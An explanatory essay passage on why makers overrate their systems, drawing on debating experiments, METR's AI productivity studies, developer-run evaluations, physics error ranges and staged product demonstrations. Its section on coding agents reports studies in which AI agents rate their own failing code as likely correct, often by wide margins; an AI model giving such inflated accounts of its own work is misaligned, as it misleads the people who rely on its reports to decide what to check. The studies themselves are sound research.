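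Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same data in *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)* and found that the results held up under other statistical models. But when they compared debaters' beliefs with their answers at the start of the tournament, those arguing for a motion had shifted by about 9 points, while those arguing against it had hardly shifted. Schwardmann and colleagues had used the adjudicators' answers as their baseline and concluded that both sides shifted equally. A person presenting a system argues for it, so the bias should affect her whichever baseline is used.

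An engineer's honest opinion of her system may become more favourable while she prepares to present it. The debating data also suggest how this happens. Debaters thought of more arguments for their own side than for the other, and failed to allow for this when they judged which side was stronger. An engineer who spends a week making slides about why her system works will probably spend little of that time on how it might fail. If her colleagues want her best estimate of its reliability, they should ask before she knows that she will be presenting it. They can't rely on the audience to correct her, because believing her own claims may well make her more convincing.

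### Experienced programmers and AI tools

METR, an AI research organisation, studied how professionals judge a tool they use in their daily work (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). It recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour.

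Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, programmers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and reported their own working times, including time spent on changes reviewers requested. Most also recorded their screens.

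Before starting their tasks, the programmers in METR's study forecast that AI would cut their working time by 24%. After the study, they estimated that AI had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Outside experts were further off, although METR had described the study to them in detail and offered to pay them for accurate forecasts. The 34 economists forecast a 39% cut, and the 54 machine-learning specialists forecast a 38% cut.

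| | Time with AI for a task that takes 60 minutes without it |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning specialists' forecast | 37 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | 46 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 48 minutes |
| Measured | 71 minutes |

METR studied only 16 programmers, so its estimate is imprecise. The confidence interval runs from a 2% to a 39% increase in working time, so the true slowdown could have been negligible. But even a 2% increase is far from the 20% saving the programmers thought they had experienced. This was overestimation in Moore and Healy's sense, though of the tool's help rather than their own skill. METR could show this because it randomly assigned which tasks the programmers did with AI, so it could compare their working times with and without AI.

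The simple averages differ by 34%, but adjusting for task difficulty reduces the difference to 19%, because the tasks randomly assigned to AI were slightly harder according to the programmers' own forecasts.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers knew their projects very well, so the AI had less to offer. The projects were large and complex, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them. Its output was often unreliable, and programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The fifth explanation is the programmers' overoptimism. They were free to stop using AI when it slowed them down, but they kept using it because they thought it was helping. Becker and colleagues had too little data to test each explanation separately, and they call this part of the analysis speculative.

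The reason the programmers failed to notice is less clear. Some told METR that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken ease for speed. None of the programmers did the same task both with and without AI, so they also had no direct comparison.

### METR's update of February 2026

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, drawn from a wider range of projects, supplied more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers and 4% less for the new ones. As in the first study, it reported these speedups as negative numbers, which has misled some readers.

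| | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 programmers | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Second study, 10 of the same programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second study, 47 new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes the original group's estimate as "essentially unchanged", which makes sense only if −18% is a slowdown. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, objects to the opposite mistake, made in posts that claimed METR had found an 18% productivity boost. The direction is right in those posts, but METR considers the data too unreliable to support any such figure. Both intervals include zero, so neither group's result rules out no effect at all. (Taking 18% less time would in any case mean getting about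 22% more done per hour.)

Selection is the larger difficulty, because by late 2025 many programmers had become unwilling to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

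Suppose a programmer has two tasks that would each take 20 hours by hand. AI cuts the first to two hours and makes no difference to the second, so her total falls from 40 hours to 22, a saving of 45%. If she submits only the second task to the experiment, the estimated saving will be zero.

METR therefore thinks its new estimates probably understate the speedup. It also found that some programmers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and that programmers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long each task had taken. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a 20% speedup after trying to correct for the missing tasks and programmers. But its author deliberately chose assumptions that favour a high figure and does not present 20% as a best guess.

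The 19% slowdown applies to programmers who knew their projects extremely well and used the tools of early 2025. METR believes that AI probably helped such programmers more by early 2026, though it calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. The tools have also improved a great deal since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as measured by METR's time horizons. Quoting the slowdown as a current figure is the same kind of mistake as a company quoting an old demonstration.

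The gap between what the programmers believed and what METR measured is a separate finding, and a change in the tools does not invalidate it. Some participants in the second study reported very large speedups. They may be right this time, but the first study is a good reason not to rely on their estimates alone.

### From these tasks to a builder's own system

METR's programmers were using AI tools that other people had made, and they had no obvious stake in the tools' success. Their error shows that people can badly overrate a system they didn't build. The study provides less evidence about whether builders do worse. The machine-learning specialists included staff of leading AI companies, the closest thing in the trial to makers of such tools, and their forecasts were almost identical to the economists'. But they were forecasting a result for a group of strangers, not judging a product they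 had worked on for years.

Professional skill offers some protection. The programmers' time forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest. But they misjudged the effect of AI, for which their daily work gave them no comparison. Builders can similarly count failures in their own workshop, which should correct many of their mistakes. They get much less feedback on how the system will perform for customers whose conditions they have never seen.

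The laboratory experiments probably overstate how much people persuade themselves in ordinary professional life. Schwardmann and colleagues found that the effect among debaters was about 21% of the average in earlier experiments. They suggest that researchers may choose laboratory tasks in which the bias can be large, and that journals may favour large effects. But a debater argues for a position for about an hour, while a founder may argue for the same product for years. These experiments don't show whether the effect grows or fades over that time.

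None of the researchers manipulated how well a builder's first demonstration went. A direct test would randomly assign teams with equally good systems to an easy or a hard first demonstration, then compare their later forecasts with how the systems performed. Without such a test, the claim that an impressive first demonstration itself makes builders overconfident is a reasonable inference from experiments on people who were not builders and were doing other tasks.

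## Developers' own evaluations compared with independent ones

Experiments on debaters and programmers give only indirect evidence of how developers judge their own systems. More direct evidence comes from cases where developers published a performance figure and independent evaluators, who neither built the system nor gain from its success, then measured its performance themselves. If the developers' figures are regularly higher, chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but overconfidence is only one of several other possible explanations.

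### Violence-risk tools and school programmes

Prisons and psychiatric hospitals use scoring schemes and checklists to judge whether a person is likely to become violent. The tools' designers sell manuals, run training sessions and work as expert witnesses, so they gain when a tool performs well. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) collected studies of the nine most commonly used tools, covering 30,165 people, and compared the studies that a tool's designer co-wrote with the rest.

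Tools for predicting whether people will offend had a diagnostic odds ratio of 6.22 in their designers' studies and 3.08 in independent ones. To calculate this measure of accuracy, the number of later offenders the tool flagged is divided by the number it did not flag, and the result is divided by the same ratio for people who did not offend. A useless tool scores 1. If a tool flags 60 of every 100 people who go on to offend, a ratio of 3.08 means that it also flags 33 of every 100 who do not. At 6.22, it flags only 19 of them. The difference matters to the people wrongly flagged because these tools can influence whether someone stays locked up.

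The finding is weaker than the non-overlapping confidence intervals (4.68 to 8.26 for designers, 2.45 to 3.88 for the others) suggest. Designers contributed only 12 of the 104 samples. The main analysis grouped people rated as moderate risk with those rated high. When Singh and colleagues grouped them with the low-risk people instead, they found no clear difference between designers and the others (p = 0.31). The gap also shrank, to 4.45 for designers against 3.04 for the others, when they counted a tool's translators as designers.

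Earlier reviews had disagreed about whether the gap exists. One found that three tools predicted offending better in their designers' studies than in independent ones, with correlations of 0.37 and 0.28. Designers of two of those tools then reanalysed the evidence and found no difference. A master's thesis supervised by designers of other tools also found none. Singh and colleagues criticise the statistics in all this earlier work, but tool designers were involved in both analyses that found no difference. None of the 25 studies co-written by a designer or translator declared a conflict of interest, although six of the 16 journals involved asked authors to do so.

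Makers of school programmes have similar incentives. Struggling American schools must choose programmes with tested, positive effects to qualify for certain federal funds, according to The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research*. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) used the What Works Clearinghouse, the US Department of Education's archive of such tests. An early version of the paper drew on about 170 studies of reading and maths, some from as far back as 1984.

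The effect size in these studies is the difference between the average scores of pupils who did and did not use a programme, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Wolf and colleagues found that effects were 1.7 times larger when the developer had conducted or paid for the study. If independent researchers found an effect of 0.10, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th, a developer's study would typically find 0.17, enough to reach the 57th. A school could easily choose the worse of two programmes because its developer had evaluated it.

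This comparison is stronger than the one for violence-risk tools because Wolf and colleagues compared studies of the same programme. The developers' results therefore cannot be higher just because developers evaluate better programmes. The two gaps are similar in size. A standard formula, ln(odds ratio) × √3/π, converts the odds ratios for the violence-risk tools into effect sizes of 1.01 in the designers' studies and 0.62 in independent ones, a ratio of 1.6.

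### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital records software, added a program to its software that repeatedly scored each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the program. Epic reported that it had an AUC ("area under the curve") of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect program would reach 1.

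*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the program on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the program raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. Epic objected that the Michigan team had not taken into account that hospitals were supposed to tune the program to their own patients before using it.

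The same program can seem excellent or useless depending on when in a patient's stay its scores are counted. An alert is useful only if it comes before the doctors suspect sepsis, but a score calculated later will look more accurate, because by then the patient's records reflect the doctors' suspicions. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined more than 77,000 stays at the same hospital. The program's AUC was 0.87 when they counted scores from the whole stay. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis, and to about 0.5, no better than chance, when they stopped at the first sign that doctors had begun to act.

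In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the program. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the program less dependent on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The Michigan results are from the earlier version.

### Error ranges in physics

Physicists evaluate their own work whenever they publish a measurement with an error range, and later, better measurements show whether the range was wide enough. In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the evidence on the speed of light and recommended 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The accepted value is now 299,792, so he was off by four times his stated uncertainty.

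In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) looked systematically for this kind of error in 27 measurements of the speed of light made between 1875 and 1958. They used each experimenter's stated uncertainty to calculate a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the true value, but only 41% of these ranges contained the value accepted later. Ranges that should have missed the true value only 2% of the time missed it 11% of the time. The stated uncertainties were generally too small, which is overprecision in Moore and Healy's sense.

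Overprecision persisted as instruments improved. Bailey (2017), in *Not Normal*, compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities, from particle physics to medicine and toxicology. If stated errors followed the usual bell curve, two measurements of the same quantity would differ by more than five times their combined uncertainty about once in 1.7 million comparisons. Bailey found such disagreements up to 100,000 times more often, or roughly once in seventeen comparisons in the worst fields. Medical researchers, often thought to have looser standards, stated their uncertainties about as well as physicists did.

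Most of these scientists had no product to sell. They allowed for the errors they had thought of, but an instrument can also be wrong in ways that nobody has thought of yet. Scientists are also tempted to search hard for mistakes when a result disagrees with the accepted value, and to stop searching once it agrees. A series of measurements can then cluster around a wrong number, with each one seeming to confirm the last.

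### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a set of simple turn-based games. People can solve all of the games, but they come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and controls what information the model has at each step.

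The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets Astra carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condense long histories to fit in the context window. The table gives Astra's scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts.

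| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Memory affected Astra's score far more than reasoning effort did. With the reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter than it did at maximum effort on the Standard harness. The higher-scoring setup also cost less, at about $19,000 for the whole set of games compared with $26,000.

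OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 at 99.9%. A footnote, attached only to Astra's score, says that OpenAI used its own harness, which changes two settings to better match real use, and that these changes do not specifically target the benchmark. The results table puts the 99.9% next to 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage had repeated the comparison without mentioning this.

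OpenAI knew how much the harness could matter. In July it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes how Sol solved all six levels of one game when OpenAI turned on two memory features. No model on the public leaderboard had got past that game's first level. If the features had also tripled Sol's 7.8%, it would have scored about 23%. Astra is far better than Sol on either harness, and the fair comparison, 62.7% against 7.8%, was already impressive.

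ARC Prize decided to publish both kinds of score from then on, clearly labelled. It explained that the Standard harness compares models under identical conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the features its maker built for it. It also declined to call Astra an artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks.

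Outsiders' measurements confirmed OpenAI's 99.9% score, unlike Epic's figure. A customer who uses Astra through OpenAI's own software, with both features on, may reasonably care more about that score than the lower one. The error was comparing it with a score from a harder test.

### Coding agents that rate their own work

In two 2026 studies, AI agents rated software they had written, and researchers checked the ratings against tests the agents could not see.

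In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. After each attempt, a reviewing agent running on the same model read the finished code and estimated the probability that it was correct. The reviewer could explore the project but not run the tests. In another version, Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewer to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

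| Model | Tasks actually solved | Average estimate, ordinary review | Average estimate, told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% |

The ordinary reviews also barely separated good code from bad, with AUCs of 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Agents that estimated their chances of success before any code existed did slightly better, but the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that the finished code looked plausible and distracted the reviewers from the difficulty of the task.

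Low estimates of success were not much more informative than high ones. When the researchers asked for estimates three quarters of the way through a task, Claude Opus 4.5's average had fallen to 17%, below its true success rate. Its estimates had also fallen slightly further on the tasks it went on to solve than on those it failed.

All three models solved few of the tasks, and in Moore and Healy's quiz experiments people overestimated themselves on hard quizzes and underestimated themselves on easy ones. The second study, *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), included a model that did much better. The study used ProgramBench, in which an agent must rebuild a program from scratch, given a working copy and the documentation but not the source code. The score is the share of hidden tests that the rebuilt program passes.

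Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 averaged 65% and 61%, and rated themselves about 20 points too high. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 82% and consistently overrated its work. It gave itself ratings in the mid-90s for several runs that scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 averaged 96.8% and usually underrated itself, typically by more than ten points. For example, it gave itself 86% for two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

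Opus 5's low ratings do not show that it has better judgement. A model that averages 96.8% cannot overrate itself by more than about three points on average, because the scale stops at 100. A model that rated every run at 86% would underrate its good runs and overrate its bad ones. On the hardest case, rebuilding the PHP programming language, Opus 5 and Sol both recognised that the work had gone badly but guessed around 70%, when the real scores were 7% and 14.5%. The experiments were preliminary and covered a limited number of runs, and the researchers asked the older and newer models for their ratings in different ways.

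These errors matter when agents write much of a company's code, because people then have time to check only some of it. A company might accept whatever the reviewing agent rates highly and send the rest to a person. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the three models solved 28% of the tasks on average, and ordinary reviewers gave 72% of the failed attempts at least a 70% chance of being correct. At those rates, a company that accepted everything rated 70% or higher would accept about 52 broken attempts out of every 100 submitted. Even if it also accepted all 28 good ones, 65% of the accepted code would be broken, compared with 72% if it accepted everything without review.

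Asking several models to predict whether an attempt will succeed does not necessarily help. Before starting work, the three models agreed in their predictions for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. These models are older than Astra and Sol, and newer ones solve more tasks, so a similar policy would let through less broken code today. The php case suggests that self-ratings can still be badly wrong on the tasks where a warning would be most useful.

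### Why the makers' figures come out higher

Developers may use their own product better than other people do. The designers of a risk tool know it well, and may train their assessors more carefully and follow the manual more strictly. Singh and colleagues found no sign that assessors' training explained the gap, but this is weak evidence because only 36% of the samples came with any report of training. Astra's scores show that results can depend heavily on how people run a system. If better implementation explains the gap, the developers' figure is accurate only for customers who can do what the developers did. A prison whose staff get one afternoon's training should expect a result closer to the independent one.

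The makers may also have tested on different people or with different measures. Nine of the 12 designers' samples in the violence-risk review concerned violent offences only, compared with 42% of the independent samples. Half of the designers' samples also used tools that leave the final judgement to a clinician, against 28% of the others, and those tools did better even in independent studies. The mix of tools accounts for part of the gap at most, since designers reported higher accuracy within both groups: 8.60 against 5.07 for the tools that rely on a clinician, and 5.38 against 2.56 for those that calculate a score. (Neither difference is statistically significant by itself.)

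When Singh and colleagues adjusted for the type of offence and the age and ethnicity of the people assessed, the authorship effect was no longer quite significant (p = 0.08). They take this as a hint that differences in these characteristics might explain the effect, but the estimate grew from 0.83 to 1.02 on the scale of their regression. It lost significance only because its margin of error grew as well.

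In education, the choice of test clearly affects the results. According to Phi Delta Kappan, an education magazine, Wolf suggested that developers may write their own assessments or leave out pupils who are unlikely to benefit. A separate analysis of the Clearinghouse's data by Wolf et al. found larger effects on tests written by people with a potential stake in the programme than on independent tests. Differences in the pupils, the quality of the studies or how schools carried out the programmes did not seem to explain this. The two kinds of test apparently measure skills that overlap very little, so a programme could teach what its developer's test covers without improving much else.

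Selective publication could produce the gap even if developers and independent researchers ran the same kinds of studies. An independent researcher usually has a government or foundation grant and must report to the funder, whereas a developer who has paid for a disappointing study can leave it unpublished. Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers do this. If a programme's true effect is 0.10 and study results vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.10, withholding the weakest 44% of studies raises the average of the rest to 0.17, which is enough to account for the whole 1.7-fold gap. If the studies are smaller and their results vary twice as widely, withholding the weakest fifth is enough. A developer who tests several versions and picks the one with the best score gets a similarly inflated result without hiding anything, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

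The coding agents are the best evidence that makers can misjudge their work even without any of these causes. The agents rated the same code that the hidden tests checked, and the researchers counted failures as well as successes. Favouritism does not explain the agents' ratings either. In a smaller experiment on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own code higher than Gemini's (74% against 51%), but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's code higher than its own (91% against 72%), and the ratings were too high in every combination.

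The comparisons of risk tools and school programmes contain no record of what the makers privately expected, so we can't conclude that human developers go wrong for the same reasons. A developer who commissions five studies and publishes the best two may know quite accurately how well the programme works.

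## How demonstrations are selected and staged

Developers can leave bad results out of a report, or arrange a demonstration so that a bad result is unlikely. The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes experiments from public displays. Specialists run an experiment because they do not know how it will turn out, and they may argue for years about what the result means. Organisers of a display have usually prepared until they are sure of the outcome, and their audience will not follow the technical argument. The two can look identical to a spectator. Collins illustrates the difference with two crashes in 1984, one in the English Midlands and one in the Californian desert.

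### The train and the flask

Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board moved used nuclear fuel by rail in steel containers called flasks. Many people doubted that a flask would survive an accident. On 17 July 1984 the Board sent a 140-tonne locomotive with three coaches down a test track at 100 miles an hour into a 48-tonne flask lying across the rails. According to *When British Railways deliberately crashed a train*, in The Railway Magazine, the crash was timed to suit the television news. It destroyed the locomotive, but the flask stayed sealed. Sir Walter Marshall, the Board's chairman, said on camera that anyone still unconvinced was "not going to be convinced by anything". Collins and Pinch (2002), in *Crash!*, interpret him as claiming that the crash had shown the flasks were safe.

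The Central Electricity Generating Board was more candid with its guests. Its brochure for the day, *Nuclear Fuel Flask Train Crash* (1984), called the event "not essentially a scientific or engineering exercise" and said that tests on scale models had given the Board total confidence that the flask would be undamaged. The flask had stayed watertight in every model test. Four months earlier, also in public, the Board had dropped a full-size flask nine metres onto an unyielding anvil, as international regulations require, and the results had closely matched those from the models.

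The environmental group Greenpeace argued that the crash was a less severe test than it looked, and the engineers' own figures support it on this point. *Smash Hit! Magnox Lesson for Today* (Tso, Vince and Young, 2007) gives a peak force on the flask of 29 meganewtons in the train crash and 75 in the drop test. The locomotive alone carried about 33 times as much energy as the falling flask, but its front crumpled and the flask moved off with it, which spread the impact over about a fifth of a second. In the drop test, the flask hit an anvil that did not give, so the impact lasted only about 15 thousandths of a second.

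The Board had expected this. In its preliminary calculations, printed in a data pack for the event, the peak force of a train crash was about half that of the drop test. Guests who read the pack could have learned that the drop test was more severe, even though the crash that television viewers saw was more dramatic and destroyed a train.

Even the drop test covered only some of what could happen to a flask on a real journey. The flask in the crash was new, forged from a single block of steel, and its design was only then replacing older ones. The drop test also used a new flask, for the innocent reason that the workshops preparing it had no licence for radioactive work. The survival of one new flask is little evidence that an old one with a hidden flaw would survive. Cracks and other flaws do not scale down with a model, so confidence that a flask won't fracture depends on testing its steel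 and inspecting it for defects. The Board's contractors had also studied the routes and listed rock outcrops, tunnel mouths and high bridges as serious hazards. Of the 77 bridges they visited, 55 were more than nine metres high, though the ground below would usually be softer than an anvil.

The brochure put the chance of "a serious accident to a flask" at one in ten million years. According to Tso and colleagues, the route study estimated that an accident as severe as the staged crash would happen once in about 75,000 years. Both figures may be right if "serious" meant an accident that would release radioactivity, but the brochure did not define the word.

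None of this makes the flasks unsafe. Tso and colleagues conclude that the whole four-year programme supported both the Board's methods and the regulations. Their evaluation is not independent, because Tso worked for Arup, the Board's main contractor on the original programme, but their conclusion rests much more on the drop tests, models and calculations than on the train crash. The public learned of the flask's safety from the crash, which was the weakest part of the evidence.

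### The fuel that was supposed not to burn

The American crash went wrong on camera. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA wanted to show that an additive could stop jet fuel from forming the fine mist that causes a fireball when an airliner's tanks break open. They spent more than four years preparing, according to NASA's *Controlled Impact Demonstration* (2009), and on 1 December 1984 they crashed a remotely piloted Boeing 720 onto prepared ground in California.

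The aircraft was supposed to land on its belly with its wings level, so that metal posts would rip open the fuel tanks but leave the cabin intact. Instead, the left wing hit first and the aircraft swung sideways. According to Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, one of the posts tore through an engine, and a huge fireball followed. The FAA gave up its plan to require the additive.

Television viewers would almost certainly have concluded that the fuel had failed, and NASA's *Left Wing of Boeing 720 Drops During CID* reaches the same conclusion. It reports that small ground tests had been promising, but that the full-scale crash showed the additive did not reduce the fire. Specialists who had worked on the fuel disagreed, arguing that the trial was not meant to reproduce a crash in which a post went through a running engine, and that ordinary fuel would have burned worse. Nobody could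 check the second claim directly, because there was no matching crash with ordinary fuel.

Collins calls this difficulty the experimenter's regress. He explains in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* that scientists cannot tell whether a repeated experiment refutes a finding unless they know it was done adequately, and they can argue about that endlessly. The additive's supporters had a real point about the wing and the engine, but they also had a strong motive to find one. If the aircraft had landed as planned and not burned, they would probably not have asked for a second crash, even though one success would have been equally weak evidence.

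The flask crash produced the result its organisers had promised, but the aircraft crash didn't. That makes the aircraft crash more informative, because conditions went beyond its organisers' control. Still, a single crash was a poor way to settle the question in either direction.

### Acting out a use that does not exist

Software demonstrations resemble theatre. The presenter plays a customer in an imaginary office or kitchen and asks the program for something a customer might want. Nobody uses the product this way yet, so the presenter is acting out a possible future. This is useful because buyers can't tell from a list of functions whether a tool would fit into a working day. A short scene lets people judge the tool, the user, the task and the setting together.

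The scene can mislead even when every click is real. A presenter may know one route through the program that works and keep to it, while a customer would soon wander off it. Some functions may be simulated, with a prepared answer appearing where the program would one day calculate one. A fluent presenter also makes a program look easy, and the audience may credit the software with the presenter's skill. (Presenters can persuade themselves too, as the debating experiments suggest.)

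Software designers have been open among themselves about staging demonstrations. In *Demo or Die*, Wagner and Capucciati (1996) describe building a demonstration of SunSoft's programming technology NEO, which they say was primarily a marketing tool and not a product. They gave it its own visual design and story. Buyers can still learn something from such a demonstration if they understand this, but it misleads them if they think they are watching the product.

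### Choosing among outputs

Selection is very easy when a program gives a different answer each time. In late 2019 The Economist published an interview about the year ahead with GPT-2, a text-generating program from OpenAI. The answers were surprisingly coherent. Tom Standage, the journalist who conducted the interview, disclosed that he had generated five answers to each question and printed the one he liked best.

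Suppose a program gives a sensible answer 40% of the time. Its chance of answering ten questions in a row sensibly is about one in 9,500. If a journalist interviewing the program can pick the best of five answers to each question, the chance of at least one sensible answer per question rises to 92%, and the chance of a sensible ten-question interview rises to about 44%. The journalist supplies the judgement that the program lacks, but readers see only the chosen answers. Selecting answers this way has a stronger effect than picking one good video from several because it happens at every question.

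Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who studies technology, praised the interview on Twitter, then posted a correction when he learned how it was made. Gary Marcus reported in the same essay for The Gradient that people had shared the original post about 75 times as often as the correction.

### Editing

In December 2023 Google launched its Gemini models with a six-minute video in which a person draws, plays games and moves objects while a voice comments, in what seems to be a live conversation. The voice conversation had not taken place. When Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, asked how Google had made the video, the company said it had used still frames from the footage and written prompts.

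The edits changed the difficulty of the task as well as its speed. In one scene, a person makes three hand gestures, one after another, and the voice recognises rock, paper, scissors. In a post for developers, Google showed that Gemini had received pictures of the three gestures together, along with a written question and a hint that it was a game. Recognising a game from three chosen pictures is much easier than recognising one in a video, where the program has to work out which moments matter.

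Google disclosed in a note with the video that it had shortened the answers and reduced the delays. Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, said that the prompts and outputs were real and that the video was meant to inspire developers. But a viewer who read the note would still have thought that the program was watching a video and listening. The American advertising industry's own watchdog later questioned the video, and Google stopped promoting it.

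### Controlling the conditions

Tesla's October 2016 video needed little trick editing. It shows a car driving from a house to the company's offices in California and parking. An opening caption says that the person in the driver's seat is there only for legal reasons and that the car is driving itself.

In Tesla's 2016 video of a car driving itself, the car followed a route chosen beforehand, using a detailed three-dimensional map that customers' cars did not have. Human drivers had taken over during practice runs, and one car had hit a fence while the team was trying to film it parking itself. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, described the filming under oath in July 2022, in a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, whose Tesla had crashed in 2018 with its driver-assistance system on. Elluswamy said the video was meant to portray what it was possible to build, not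 what customers could buy in 2016. Reuters reported his testimony in January 2023.

A map and a rehearsed route make driving far easier, because the engineers can find and correct each mistake along that road. A finished run shows that the car can drive that road after such preparation, but it is weak evidence about the next road. Elluswamy's description of the video's purpose would have worked as a caption, but the actual caption was in the present tense, and people were deciding whether to buy the car. Tesla settled the Huang family's case in April 2024, just before the trial, so no jury ruled on what the video had led anyone to believe.

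### Showing what is not yet ready

At its conference in June 2024, Apple presented a version of Siri, its voice assistant, that could use a person's own messages and e-mails. A woman asks it when her mother's flight lands, what they have planned for lunch, and how long the drive from the airport will take. Apple used these features to advertise its next iPhone. In March 2025 it announced that the features would take longer than expected and withdrew an advertisement that featured them, and customers sued for false advertising.

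John Gruber, who has written about Apple for decades, pointed out that the company had never shown journalists the new Siri working live, and argued that it had presented a concept as a product. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, rejected that in June 2025, saying the presentation used footage of real, working software that had not been reliable enough to release. Bloomberg had reported that an Apple manager told his staff the features worked properly between two thirds and 80% of the time.

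If all of that is right, Apple's system worked, but not reliably. At those rates, and if each request succeeded or failed independently, all three requests in a conversation like the one in the presentation would succeed between 30% and 51% of the time. A team could film such a conversation in an afternoon and still be a year or more from a reliable product. Federighi's account also suggests that a demonstration can mislead the company that makes it, since Apple had promised a date. We cannot tell from his account how confident Apple's engineers were during filming.

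### The same practice in numbers

A table of scores can hide the same kind of choice as a film. Chatbot Arena, now run by the company LMArena, ranks AI models by asking members of the public to vote for the better of two anonymous answers. A model's rating comes from its wins and losses, and a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, involving 243 models from 42 developers. It found that a few large companies had privately tested many unreleased variants and could choose which one to publish. Meta had tested 27 in the months before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, trying ten variants and keeping the best raised the top score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered two identical copies of one model, and the copies' ratings differed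 by 17 points.

LMArena replied that any developer could test variants before release, that its policy had been public for a year, and that the simulation treated a better model's lead as if it were luck. The last objection has some merit, because a gain of 100 points requires variants that differ in quality. If each variant receives 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, chance alone gives its rating a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the best of 27 equally good variants would be overrated by about 13 points on average.

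A model variant can be better at winning votes without being better at much else. Meta's first Llama 4 entry on LMArena, which reached second place in April 2025, was an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model that people could download. When LMArena added the released version, it ranked around 32nd. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and tightened its policies to prevent a repeat.

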